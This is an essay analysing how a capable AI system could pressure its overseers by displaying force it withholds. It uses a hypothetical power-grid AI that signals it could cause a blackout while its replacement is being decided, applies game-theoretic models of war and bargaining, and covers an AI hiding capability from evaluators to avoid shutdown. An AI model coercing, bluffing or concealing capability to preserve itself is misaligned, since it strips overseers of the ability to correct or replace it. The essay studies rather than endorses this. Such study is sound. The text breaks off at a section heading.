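# Displayed restraint as coercion: how a powerful AI could pressure human institutions by showing force it withholds

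## What counts as coercion by restraint

Coercion means getting someone to choose what you want by making harm depend on their choice. Displayed restraint means showing others that you have a harmful capability and are not using it. The two can overlap, because a party may intend to hold back only while it gets its way. States have long pressured one another like this. Capable AI systems might be able to do the same, since some may come to run services that people cannot easily do without. A display of restraint by such a system might sway its overseers, the people and institutions able to correct, restrict, replace or shut it down.

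In a hypothetical case, an AI system schedules a regional power grid, deciding which plants run, how much each supplies and which lines carry the load. While the company that operates the grid is deciding whether to replace the system with a rival product, the system sends it a report that nobody requested. The report contains a sequence of switching commands, proof from the system's logs that it had the access to issue them on Tuesday evening, and a simulation in which they black out the region. The system did not issue the commands. The report makes no request and does not mention the replacement.

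The operator's staff could read the document as a threat to send the commands next time unless they keep the system. They could read it as reassurance, with no threat attached, that the system's goals are compatible with theirs, because it had power over the whole region and left it alone. Or they could read it as an honest safety report, like one a conscientious engineer would file on discovering that an account has far more access than it should. The text fits all three readings. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the text, chiefly about what the system would do if the operator went ahead and why it sent the report.

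### Force, persuasion and threats

Most of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates coercion from brute force. Someone using brute force takes what they want, and only the other side's strength can stop them. Someone using coercion has to work on the other side's wishes and fears to make them hand it over. If the grid system locked the engineers out of the control room, that would be brute force, and their opinion of the replacement would no longer matter. If it leaves them free to replace it but makes a blackout the consequence, it is coercing them. Persuasion attaches no penalty. The system might show that its rival wastes fuel, and the operator can judge the argument.

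Usage varies on whether coercion includes physical force. Kiener's entry "Coercion" in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* counts physical force as one type, alongside a "volitional" type, in which someone arranges a person's situation so that they must act in a certain way to avoid harm. Only the volitional type matters for displayed restraint, so "coercion" here means that type alone. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that military officers are comfortable with deterrence but dislike being told that they coerce, because the word has overtones of blackmail.

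Schelling treats coercion as a form of bargaining. It requires the victim to know what the coercer wants and to believe that refusing will bring the harm and complying will avoid it. It also requires that the two sides' interests not be wholly opposed. If the grid system valued a blackout for its own sake, the operator would have nothing to offer it.

Schelling's remark that withheld violence "can look clean, even merciful" applies directly to displayed restraint. In 1847 American forces traded Mexico City for everything they wanted from the war, with little brutality and without having to say what they could do to the city. Schelling thinks the Mexican government had undoubtedly understood the threat a month earlier, when American guns were shelling Vera Cruz and General Scott refused to let women, children and neutrals leave. A kidnapper who returns the victim unharmed after collecting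 the ransom has still committed a kidnapping. The absence of damage is therefore weak evidence that nobody made a threat, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an action, and compellence uses one to bring about a change in behaviour. Schelling introduced the word "compellence", for want of a better one, in the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. A deterrer can make the threat and wait, but a compeller has to start something and set a deadline, because "otherwise tomorrow never comes". "Do not replace me" is a deterrent demand, and the operator can see that doing nothing would satisfy it. "Give me the neighbouring region as well" is compellent, and leaves unclear by when, with which permissions, and what the system will want afterwards.

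Giving in also looks different in the two cases. When the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, nobody could believe it had been about to do so anyway. Someone who yields to a deterrent threat can claim never to have planned the forbidden act, and outsiders cannot easily tell. A grid operator that drops the replacement can tell its board that the old system was good value. This is probably the biggest difficulty for anyone overseeing the operator, because successful deterrence would leave hardly any evidence. The two kinds of threat can overlap, however. Once the operator has signed with the new supplier and begun to transfer control, a threat meant to stop the work becomes partly compellent, as Schelling observed of threats to stop any activity already under way.

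The threat "One more step and I shoot" can deter only because it carries, in Schelling's words, "the implicit assurance, 'And if you stop I won't.'" If the gunman will shoot regardless, nobody has a reason to stop. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro build a theory on this point. They argue that a challenger needs both a credible threat to punish defiance and a credible assurance of restraint after compliance. They distinguish this coercive assurance from what the literature on states calls strategic reassurance, in which a state tries to convince its adversaries that its intentions are benign.

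Both can come out as "I will not harm you", but coercive assurance has a condition attached. "Keep me and the power stays on" is coercive assurance. "The power stays on whatever you decide" is reassurance. The grid report contains neither sentence, so the staff have to guess which one belongs there. (Whether they should believe it is a further difficulty, and it grows with the power of the party giving the assurance.)

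### The baseline problem

*Credible Commitments* (Slantchev, 2014) defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent goes along with them. Applying these definitions requires a baseline against which to measure costs and benefits. Schelling noted that the difference between a threat and a promise "sometimes depends on where the baseline is located" (quoted in World Politics Review's *The Changing Nature of Coercive Power*). For example, once people have come to expect a payment, withholding it can feel like a punishment.

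Modern philosophical work on coercion begins with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, P coerces Q into not doing A under the following conditions. P aims to keep Q from choosing A, and communicates to Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than refraining. Q finds this credible and does not do A, partly to make that consequence less likely. The grid report meets little of this on its face, since it describes a capability and ties no consequence to any choice. The account also requires the coercion to succeed, so if the operator replaces the system anyway, there was at most an attempt. Some philosophers, including Grant Lamond, prefer to separate successful coercion from the coerciveness of the attempt. Overseers have good reason to care about failed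 attempts, because the next one may work.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, which is what normally happens. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber's victim who keeps the wallet gets hurt, and people normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who does not pay the travel agent gets no holiday, which is how things normally stand, so the agent is making an offer. If the grid system promises to leave the supply alone provided the operator renews its contract, the less welcome outcome is a blackout and the baseline is a working grid. The promise is therefore a threat, however politely the system phrases it.

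The procedure depends on knowing what is normal. Nozick's phrase, the "normal or natural or expected" course of events, can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, an owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does A. This is an offer if the baseline is the owner's habit, but a threat if the baseline is what people owe each other. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave presumably prefers not to be beaten at all, which would make the proposal a threat.

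The reasoning in the slave case also applies to automated systems. Suppose minor sabotage had become so common across the industry that operators expected a little every month, and a system promised one month without it in return for a longer contract. Hardly anyone would call this a generous offer, though it would be one by the statistical baseline, because the operator was entitled to a month without sabotage all along.

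Few philosophers have accepted Nozick's reliance on preference. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed letting them decide every case. The Stanford entry objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so a utility that cuts off people who do not pay would be coercing them, when it seems to be engaged in ordinary commerce. Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book uses a moral baseline instead. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* records that even Wertheimer allowed for several useful baselines, and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

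Moralised tests have their own trouble with legitimate threats. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, and rightly so. Kiener gives this as one reason other philosophers try to define coercion without moral terms.

David Zimmerman's version is the most useful for thinking about AI. Suppose an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job whose meager pay would keep them alive. Zimmerman calls this coercive, even though it looks like an offer, if the person is still on the island only because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. He compares the proposal with the situation the person would be in without the employer's interference. Similarly, a grid system that had let the manual procedures lapse, or had kept the only accurate model of the network to itself, could truthfully tell the operator that life without it would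 be worse. On Zimmerman's test, the system could still be coercive. According to the Stanford entry, the dispute is partly verbal, since any coercion seems to lie in stopping the boats rather than in the job offer. On either description, the employer has done something wrong before making the offer.

### Withholding work and withholding sabotage

The sociologist Charles Tilly's 1985 essay "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime" distinguishes a protector, who shields people from a danger that comes from elsewhere, from a racketeer, who creates the danger and then charges for the shield. Tilly argued that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or of its own making. By the same distinction, a system that offers to guard a power grid against outside hackers is selling a service, but one that offers to guard the grid against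 the system's own attacks is running a racket, because the operator would have no reason to value its restraint if it were not dangerous.

Work is different, because it has value of its own. If the system declines to schedule the grid after its contract ends, the operator loses something it has no obvious claim to keep. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a related objection that Harry Frankfurt made to Nozick. A merchant who raises prices leaves the customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

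Stopping work can do as much damage as sabotage. Schelling describes landlords who get rid of tenants by shutting off the water and electricity, which is slower than throwing them out and less likely to start a fight. In June 1945 President Truman cut off the French army's supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the pressure worked. Schelling treats both as coercive pressure, although the landlords and Truman only stopped providing something.

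A landlord who cuts off the electricity of a tenant who has paid the rent is withholding something the tenant is entitled to, while a utility company that cuts off a customer for not paying the bill is not. Whether the grid system is entitled to stop working depends largely on how much notice it gives and whether anyone else can take over. If it gives a year's warning and hands over its models, it is withholding work, but stopping at six o'clock on a January evening, when nobody can step in, is much closer to sabotage, even if the contract permits it.

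Kiener uses blackmail to show that a threat can be illegitimate even when the threatened act is legitimate. Reporting a crime to the police is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial is not, because reporting the crime has no proper connection with the demand. Similarly, the grid system might properly tell a regulator about the operator's safety breaches, but it could not properly offer to stay silent in exchange for a renewed contract.

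### Threats and warnings

Reading the grid report as honest requires a way to distinguish a threat from a warning. In an example from Nozick, whose variants are set out in a companion handout also called *Coercion* (2026), an employer announces that the business will close if the union wins a vote. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote. It is a warning if the employer would close anyway and tells the workers only to inform them. The hard variant is an employer who would close anyway but says so to sway the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning too, because the employer did not decide to close in order to make the union less attractive. The handout compares this case to a teacher telling a lazy student that they are going to fail, and notes that critics may find the distinction unstable.

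The grid report could easily be the hard variant. The access is real and the staff need to know about it, but the system may also have noticed that a frightening document could help its prospects in the week of the decision. The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because permissions change hands when a system is replaced, and an honest engineer would want the flaw on record by then.

Coercion also requires that the target know they have been threatened. Nozick added this condition to exclude a case in which someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning to shoot, but the hearer has noticed a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for friendly advice, and stops. Under this condition, grid engineers are not coerced if they mistake an intended threat for a routine access bug and drop the replacement because of the bug.

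Bluffing does not excuse a threat. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way. On this view, a system that hinted at a blackout it would never cause would likely be doing something worse than exaggerating the risk that a storm would cause one.

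### Three forms of pressure

A capable system can exert pressure in three forms. In an explicit conditional threat, the system states both the demand and the harm, as in "cancel the replacement or I will cut the supply." Nozick's account of coercion fits this form well.

A tacit display shows the capability without stating the demand. The grid report is one, if the system sent it to affect the decision. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, each aware that the other is doing the same. Writing about the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965, Schelling suggested that vague demands, though hard to understand, can be less embarrassing to comply with. They are also easier to deny. But the target may guess wrong, and an operator who cannot work out the demand may conclude that no concession would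 be enough and switch the system off.

Fearful deference can occur without any message. Suppose the system never sent a report and intends nothing, but the engineers worked out for themselves what it could do. Nobody wants to be the person who provokes it, so they quietly postpone its replacement to next year, then to the year after.

Whether fearful deference is coercion depends on the definition of coercion, but there is a strong case that it is not. Kiener notes that almost all theorists require a person or group to exert the coercion, and do not count mere circumstances. In Nozick's account, the coercer, P, has an aim and communicates a claim, but this system has no such aim and has communicated no such claim. Lamond looks for a deliberate attempt to apply pressure by setting back someone's interests. Even Joel Feinberg, who measures coercion by how frightening the alternatives seem to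 the person facing them, requires the coercer to make a threat and actively take control of that person's options. Without some such requirement, a harmless neighbour would be coercing anyone who had an unusual terror of them, and every powerful machine would coerce people merely by existing.

The case for treating restraint as coercion starts from the power one party holds over another. John Stuart Mill wrote that when the law bound a wife to live with her husband and submit to whatever tyranny he might choose to inflict, there was "some ground for regarding every act done by her as done under coercion". His argument applies even if a particular husband never makes a threat. Kiener reports a similar view of prisoners, whose confinement may leave them feeling unable to refuse anything a guard asks, a feeling that may eventually amount to coercion. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*,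 Anderson (2010) objects to the tradition of reducing coercion to pressure on the will by threats. Anderson focuses instead on the coercer's ability to enforce decisions about what others do, so that a standing threat such as the criminal law can be coercive even when nobody can point to a specific action it changed.

These examples give only limited support for calling the grid case coercion. Somebody passed the marriage law and somebody locked the cell, and Anderson still requires the coercer to create the imbalance of power or draw on it. Similarly, under Joan McGregor's account of bargaining power, coercion occurs when the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker, and the stronger decides to take advantage. A system that intends nothing does not meet the last condition. It would meet it if it noticed the engineers' fear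 and used it, or if it chose to keep them afraid when a plain statement would have ended their fear.

Fearful deference is not coercion by the system under the definition used here, because nobody has made harm depend on the operator's choice. That answers a question about blame, but proponents of the wider view have a point that it leaves open whether anyone should treat the renewed contract as the operator's free decision. Kiener stresses that claims about coercion serve different purposes in different contexts, and that what counts as coercion for one purpose may not count for another. A regulator who learns that the operator renewed the contract out of fear would be right to discount the renewal as evidence that the system is good, even if the system did nothing wrong.

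No published evidence directly addresses a case like the power grid. Most of what researchers know about threats and restraint concerns states, and comes from the historical record or from studies such as Cebul and colleagues' survey of US citizens about an imaginary dispute with China. The evidence about AI systems comes mostly from simulated scenarios written by researchers. Neither kind of evidence necessarily applies to the power grid case. Schelling warned against treating even a government as one person, because the officials whom a threat frightens may not be the ones who decide, and giving in may require a shift of authority between factions. A grid operator, with its engineers, board and regulator, is in much the same position. The evidence about states may therefore be a better guide to how institutions respond to pressure from an AI system than to how the system itself would behave.

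## How showing withheld force can change a bargain

### Harm held in reserve

Schelling argues that brute force works when it is used, but the power to hurt "is most successful when held in reserve", because victims give in to avoid harm that is still to come. Damage already done gains the coercer nothing directly, and once the coercer has done all the damage it can, the victim has no reason left to comply.

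Schelling's purest example is hostage-taking. Early in his career, Genghis Khan exterminated defeated enemies because he thought they would always be a danger. Later he forced captives, including women, children and old men, to march ahead of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the Gallic tribes he trusted least, which let him threaten those tribes without sending an expedition. The captives were useful only while they were alive. Similarly, the grid system could probably use its switching commands to cause a blackout only once, because the engineers would cut off its access that same night.

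Coercers often show their power by using some of it. Xenophon describes a Persian leader who burned a group of villages to the ground, then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people hiding there that their homes would be next. Schelling likewise reads the bombing of Hiroshima as a threat aimed at the survivors in Tokyo. Displayed restraint shows power without using any of it. The grid report uses logs and a simulation instead of a small blackout, which is less provoking but easier to doubt.

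A threat can also obtain things that force cannot. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold, which hurts a prisoner only while he resists and so gets him to walk to jail. Force alone could drag him there, but it could not make him sign a contract or repair a transformer. An AI system that depends on people for such work would have a use for threats even if it could overpower them.

### The bargaining model of war

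Political scientists estimate how much leverage withheld harm gives by using the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, July 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. The model doesn't depend much on whether these are one system, many copies or a loose alliance, and it doesn't require a view about machine minds. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), Mohseni uses a related model and assumes only that AI systems behave as if they had preferences.

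Two sides dispute a pot of resources, which we can treat as having size 1. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If the AI wins with probability p, its expected return from fighting is p(1 − d), and it will refuse any settlement worth less. Humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting and will insist on at least that, so the most they will concede is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein's manuscript prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the amount humans keep, not the amount they give up.)

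Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot, so that d = 0.2, and both sides put the AI's chance of winning at 0.3. The AI expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a fight. Humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so they will concede up to 0.44. The bargaining range, where a settlement is better for both sides than fighting, therefore gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44. If both sides put the AI's chance at 0.6, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

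In both cases the range is 0.2 wide. Its width always equals d, the amount a fight would destroy, because the two sides can share that amount if they agree. So in the model, as long as both sides have the same estimate of p and trust each other to keep to the terms, some deal is always better for both than fighting.

The AI's present share also matters, because the AI prefers fighting to the status quo only if p(1 − d) is more than that share. With a winning chance of 0.6 it expects 0.48 from a fight, so a system that already controlled half of what was in dispute would expect to end up with less by starting one, and its threat to do so would be hard to believe. The model also assumes that the sides can divide what is in dispute. They could probably do this in the grid case by bargaining over the length of the contract, the number of regions or the permissions that come with the job, although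 whether to replace the system looks like an all-or-nothing question.

### What a believed display changes

War becomes possible in this model when the two sides disagree about p. Suppose the AI knows its chance of winning is 0.6 and humans believe it is 0.3. The AI will not settle for less than 0.48, and humans will not concede more than 0.44. No deal is acceptable to both sides, although both would be better off with one than with war. The table shows this case and others, all with d = 0.2.

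| Estimates of the AI's chance of winning | Least the AI accepts | Most humans concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.44 | Deal possible |
| Both 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | Deal possible |
| AI 0.6, humans 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.44 | No deal |
| AI 0.5, humans 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Narrow range |
| AI 0.3, humans 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.68 | Wide range |

If the AI in the third row shows what it can do and humans believe it, their estimate rises to 0.6 and the range reopens at 0.48 to 0.68. The AI then gets more than humans had been willing to give, and the two sides avoid a fight. Humans end up with less than they had expected, but any deal in the new range leaves them at least 0.32, which is what they could really have expected from a fight (0.4 × 0.8).

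Sometimes a display only lets the AI ask for more, because the two sides could have reached a deal without it. In the fourth row, the AI's true chance of winning is 0.5, and a deal between 0.40 and 0.44 was available without any display. A believed display would raise the upper limit to 0.60. In general, disagreement rules out a deal only when the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. If fighting would destroy only a tenth of the pot, a gap of more than about 0.11 is enough. If it would destroy half, no disagreement is large enough, because even people certain of winning would concede up to half the pot to avoid the damage.

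Even when people believe an AI's display of force, the AI may ask for too much and end up in a fight. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how much the target would give up to avoid war. A larger demand would gain more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. Sechser finds that greater military power leads coercers to make riskier demands, so stronger coercers may be less likely to win without fighting. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finnish territory and bases to protect Leningrad. He was sure that Finland would not dare resist, and he hardly reduced his original demands. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union won the war that followed and took more land than it had asked for, but lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers. An AI system that had convinced everyone of its strength could similarly end up in a fight if it misjudged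 how much its overseers would put up with.

### Goldstein's causes of war between AI and humanity

Goldstein argues that disagreement about who would win is especially likely between humans and AI, and gives seven reasons why AI strength is hard to judge. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, measure things like the share of exam questions answered correctly, and nobody knows how to convert such scores into a chance of winning a conflict. The fighting might be largely digital, over access to information or control of parts of the internet, and people have little experience of such conflicts. Weapons that work on humans may do nothing to machines. Human rivals have often fought before, but AI and humanity have never fought a war. Researchers have limited insight into how AI systems reach their decisions. The systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones they were tested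 in. They may also act far faster than humans can follow.

These reasons show only that estimates will be poor, whereas the model requires the two sides to disagree. If both were equally uninformed, they might reach the same poor estimate. Goldstein acknowledges this and gives three reasons to expect disagreement. One is that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Another is that many people assume AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and so may treat human victory as certain. In the worked example, such people would concede at most 0.2, and any AI with a better than one-in-four chance of winning would refuse.

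The third reason is bluffing. In the last row of the table, the AI's true chance is 0.3, but it has persuaded humans that it is 0.6. It would have accepted 0.24, and it can now get as much as 0.68. Since a weak system gains so much from looking strong, sensible overseers will discount any display that a weak system could also produce. The operator's staff could check the grid report's access logs against their own records, but the system produced the blackout simulation itself, so they would want to rerun it. Goldstein expects bluffs to have a larger effect than usual in this setting because people know so little about AI capabilities.

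According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), general progress in AI may not fix bargaining failures of this kind by default, because they come from strategic incentives to keep information private rather than from a lack of ability. A more capable system might be better at proving its strength, but it would probably also be better at faking it.

Goldstein's other main causes of war are power shifts and missing focal points. In a power shift, one side expects the other to grow too strong to be held to today's bargain. A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone, so people can settle on it without discussion. Schelling thought such points help keep wars limited. Rivers, coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and ordinary explosives give both sides an obvious place to stop. Goldstein doubts that AI and humanity would have many focal points. Civilians get some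 protection in human wars because each side has its own to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory.

Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that holds back gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both sides do best if both choose limited war, but holding back is the better choice only if you think the other side is more likely than not to do the same. A display of restraint could run into the same problem. If the grid system left the power on but began altering maintenance schedules, it might think it was still holding back, while the engineers might conclude that the attack had started.

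Goldstein also briefly mentions three factors from the study of human wars: the pressure to decide quickly, the fear that grows between groups when their relative positions change, and the temptation for politicians to blame AI for economic troubles. Goldstein argues that several conditions that usually keep rivals at peace may be absent, but does not estimate how likely a war is. The whole argument depends on AI systems coming to have goals that conflict with ours and enough power to fight for them.

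### Reasons to hide strength

A strong AI system may not want everyone to know how strong it is, for reasons explained in *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010), which begins with a puzzle from the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying the country. China hid its army, even though the obvious way to stop the Americans was to let them see how large it was. Chinese troops moved along mountain roads and hid under camouflage by day, and any unit that had to march in daylight was under orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command, with more than 440,000 soldiers on its own side, thought it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, when there were over 300,000. General MacArthur launched a "home by Christmas" offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese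 counterattack shattered it.

Schelling had found the secrecy hard to explain, since an open deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev argues that a strong side's aims conflict. It wants the opponent to think it strong during bargaining, but if bargaining fails, it wants the opponent to have thought it weak and so be unprepared. If an open deployment had failed to deter the Americans, their aircraft could have destroyed much of the army before it reached the front.

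In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is weak or strong and makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The opponent does not know that side's strength and can either accept the demand or fight. Before fighting, the opponent can spend resources on extra preparation, which is worthwhile only if the side making the demand is strong.

Suppose a strong AI system would beat unprepared humans with probability 0.8 and prepared humans with probability 0.5, while a weak one would do so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.25, respectively. Humans lose a tenth of the pot by preparing, and each side loses another tenth if they fight. Slantchev's formulas then imply that humans will prepare if they think the system is strong with a probability above 20%.

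If humans start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is strong, the model has an equilibrium in which a strong system sometimes pretends to be weak. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A weak system always demands half the pot. A strong one demands 0.7 of the pot three times out of four and otherwise demands half. Humans always accept the smaller demand, but they reject the larger one two times out of three and go into the fight prepared. The larger demand therefore gives a strong system 0.5 on average, the same as the smaller one. With other numbers, a strong system does better if humans reject its smaller demand, because it gains more from fighting an unprepared opponent than from the deal.

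The model implies less pretence when surprise is more valuable, though one might expect more. If the strong system's chance of winning against unprepared humans rises from 0.8 to 0.9, it feigns weakness about 17% of the time instead of 25%. Humans have more to fear from being caught unprepared, so they prepare on slighter suspicion, and the system has to ask for less to avoid alarming them. The system also feigns weakness less often, only about 4% of the time, if the cost of preparation falls from 0.1 to 0.06. These percentages come from made-up inputs, but the direction of each effect follows from the model.

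Slantchev concludes that an actor that makes no costly show of strength is not necessarily weak. The mechanism applies wherever a threat might provoke a response that weakens the threat. The grid system's threat is an example, because an operator who learns about the system's access can revoke it.

Mohseni gives a different reason for hiding, unrelated to preparing for a fight. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and evaluators notice hiding with probability η. If the AI values continuing at V, it will hide as long as doing so sacrifices less than (1 − η)V. For example, a system that values continuing at 100 and faces a 30% chance of detection would give up as much as 70 to look less capable than it is.

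Mohseni proves that under these conditions every highly capable AI hides its capability, whatever its alignment, provided that such systems are not too common and that capability and alignment are independent. The result covers equilibria in which nobody randomises. Even an AI with goals much like ours would hide if it wanted to keep operating, so concealment would not show that a system was misaligned. The result does not apply to an AI that did not mind being halted, because it would not have this motive to hide.

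### A simple test for displaying or hiding

The choice between displaying and hiding can be put as a rough test, offered here as an illustration and not as an established result. Displaying is better than hiding if

chance of concession × value of concession > chance of shutdown × value of continuing.

Suppose a display of force has a 40% chance of winning a concession worth 10, and continuing to operate is worth 100. The expected gain from the display is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the display brings a shutdown chance of more than 4%, the expected loss is larger than the gain, and the system does better to hide its force.

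A far-sighted system could easily value continued operation at ten times the concession. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a fixed reward in every period and values each period at 99% of the one before. If nobody ever shuts it down, its future is worth 100 periods' reward, so the concession would be worth ten periods of ordinary work. If it already faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, its future is worth only about 50 periods' reward, and the threshold in the test rises from 4% to about 8%.

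A system with little to lose has reason to take much bigger risks. Suppose the grid system expects a 90% chance that the operator will replace it if it keeps quiet, so keeping quiet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If sending the report gives it a 40% chance of keeping its job, sending it is worth 40, even though the attempt will probably fail. On this reasoning, displays should come mostly from systems that are about to lose their position, and a system that expects to keep its position for a long time should keep quiet.

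The test is crude. It should count only the extra chance of shutdown that the display creates, since a system that hides its force may be shut down too. Hiding is also risky, because overseers who discover it may trust the system even less than if it had been open. Overseers can also respond with something between giving in and shutting the system down, such as removing some of its permissions. The system would have to guess all of these numbers, and a cautious one might hide just because it could not rule out a 5% chance of shutdown.

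States face a similar problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals might take preventive action if they merely believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. In Saklakov's model, a display could be fatal. The AI can put itself permanently beyond human control by accepting a one-off penalty, and the attempt always succeeds. Saklakov proves that if the AI would be no worse off for doing this, and both sides know it, no stable peace is possible, and either humans shut the AI down or it acts first.

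In Goldstein's model, by contrast, learning the AI's true strength can preserve peace. The main difference is that Goldstein's parties can divide the pot, so better information helps them find a division that both prefer to war. Saklakov's model has no pot to divide, so humans who learn that the AI would gain from a takeover can only try to prevent it. Real overseers would probably be able to offer concessions but unsure whether any would satisfy the system for long.

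### When a stronger side need not bargain

Goldstein limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones would not need to negotiate, just as people don't negotiate with ants. In the formulas, a vastly stronger AI has p close to 1 and d close to 0, because it is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the AI will accept no less than about 0.98 of the pot, and humans will concede up to about 0.99. There is still a bargaining range, but it only determines whether humans keep one or two hundredths of the pot.

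However, leverage is probably a better measure than strength of where this limit falls. People don't bargain with ants partly because ants have nothing to offer them. Schelling's prisoner is much weaker than the police, but they coerce him rather than drag him because it is easier if he walks. In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it. That leverage comes from the share of its output that the AI would lose without human help and from the losses humans could impose on it if bargaining failed.

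Suppose humans need 35% of all resources to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them and they could reduce it by a further 10%, their leverage is 40%, and a deal that protects them is possible. If those figures fall to 10% and 5%, their leverage is only 15%, which is too little to secure a 35% share. The share that humans need may also fall, since AI would make each unit of resources more productive for them. Mohseni's condition for mutually beneficial exchange depends on how much the AI relies on people, and does not directly include how capable it is. That this reliance will decline as capability grows is an assumption, as Mohseni says openly.

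Even where bargaining continues, it may not protect people very well. It guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down, and a strong AI can ensure that this would leave people with very little. Mohseni points out that a settlement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni attributes to Barnett (2024) the more hopeful idea that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, but not for one that wants unlimited land and energy.

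### Does the argument need mutual vulnerability?

Schelling wrote during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. One could object that his whole argument depends on that situation and applies little to an AI system that people could not hurt in return. Womack gives this objection some support in *Contra Schelling*, arguing that Schelling is at his best when exploring risk "in a context of mutual vulnerability".

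Coercion by threat does not require that the victim be able to strike back. Schelling says that one side's power to hurt is typically not reduced by the other side's power to hurt back, since armies can block each other but the suffering on one side does not cancel the suffering on the other. Threats of pure violence are most conspicuous between unequal countries, where nobody doubts who would win. Hitler could threaten Austria brutally because Austria could not seriously resist. Womack also recognises that much of *Arms and Influence* concerns American pressure on countries without nuclear weapons, and that Schelling assumed American superiority in those cases.

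A better objection is that Schelling expected too much from one-sided threats. In Womack's account, Schelling could not imagine that a "third-rate adversary" like North Vietnam would go on resisting once the United States had begun to bomb its cities. North Vietnam did go on resisting, and the United States failed. The bargaining model allows for such a case if the weaker side cares enough about the outcome to accept enormous losses, but then an observer cannot predict who will give way from a display of overwhelming strength alone.

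Schelling grants that the willingness to hurt, and the credibility of a threat, depend on how much the other side can do in return, so the coercer's own vulnerability still matters. The grid operator can switch its system off, and would almost certainly do so in response to a blackout. If the system values its own future, its threat is hard to believe while the operator is still deciding whether to replace it. The threat becomes easier to believe once the operator has decided on replacement, because the system then has nothing left to protect. A system with copies running in many countries would have less to fear from any one operator, so its threats could be credible much earlier.

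## Why a powerful party's restraint is hard to believe

The grid system could fail to get its contract renewed even if everyone believed its threat. The operator will give in only if it expects a blackout after refusing and no blackout after renewing. But the steps a coercer takes to make its threat credible tend to undermine its assurance that it will spare a target who complies, a problem Pauly (2024) calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*.

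### Two beliefs at once

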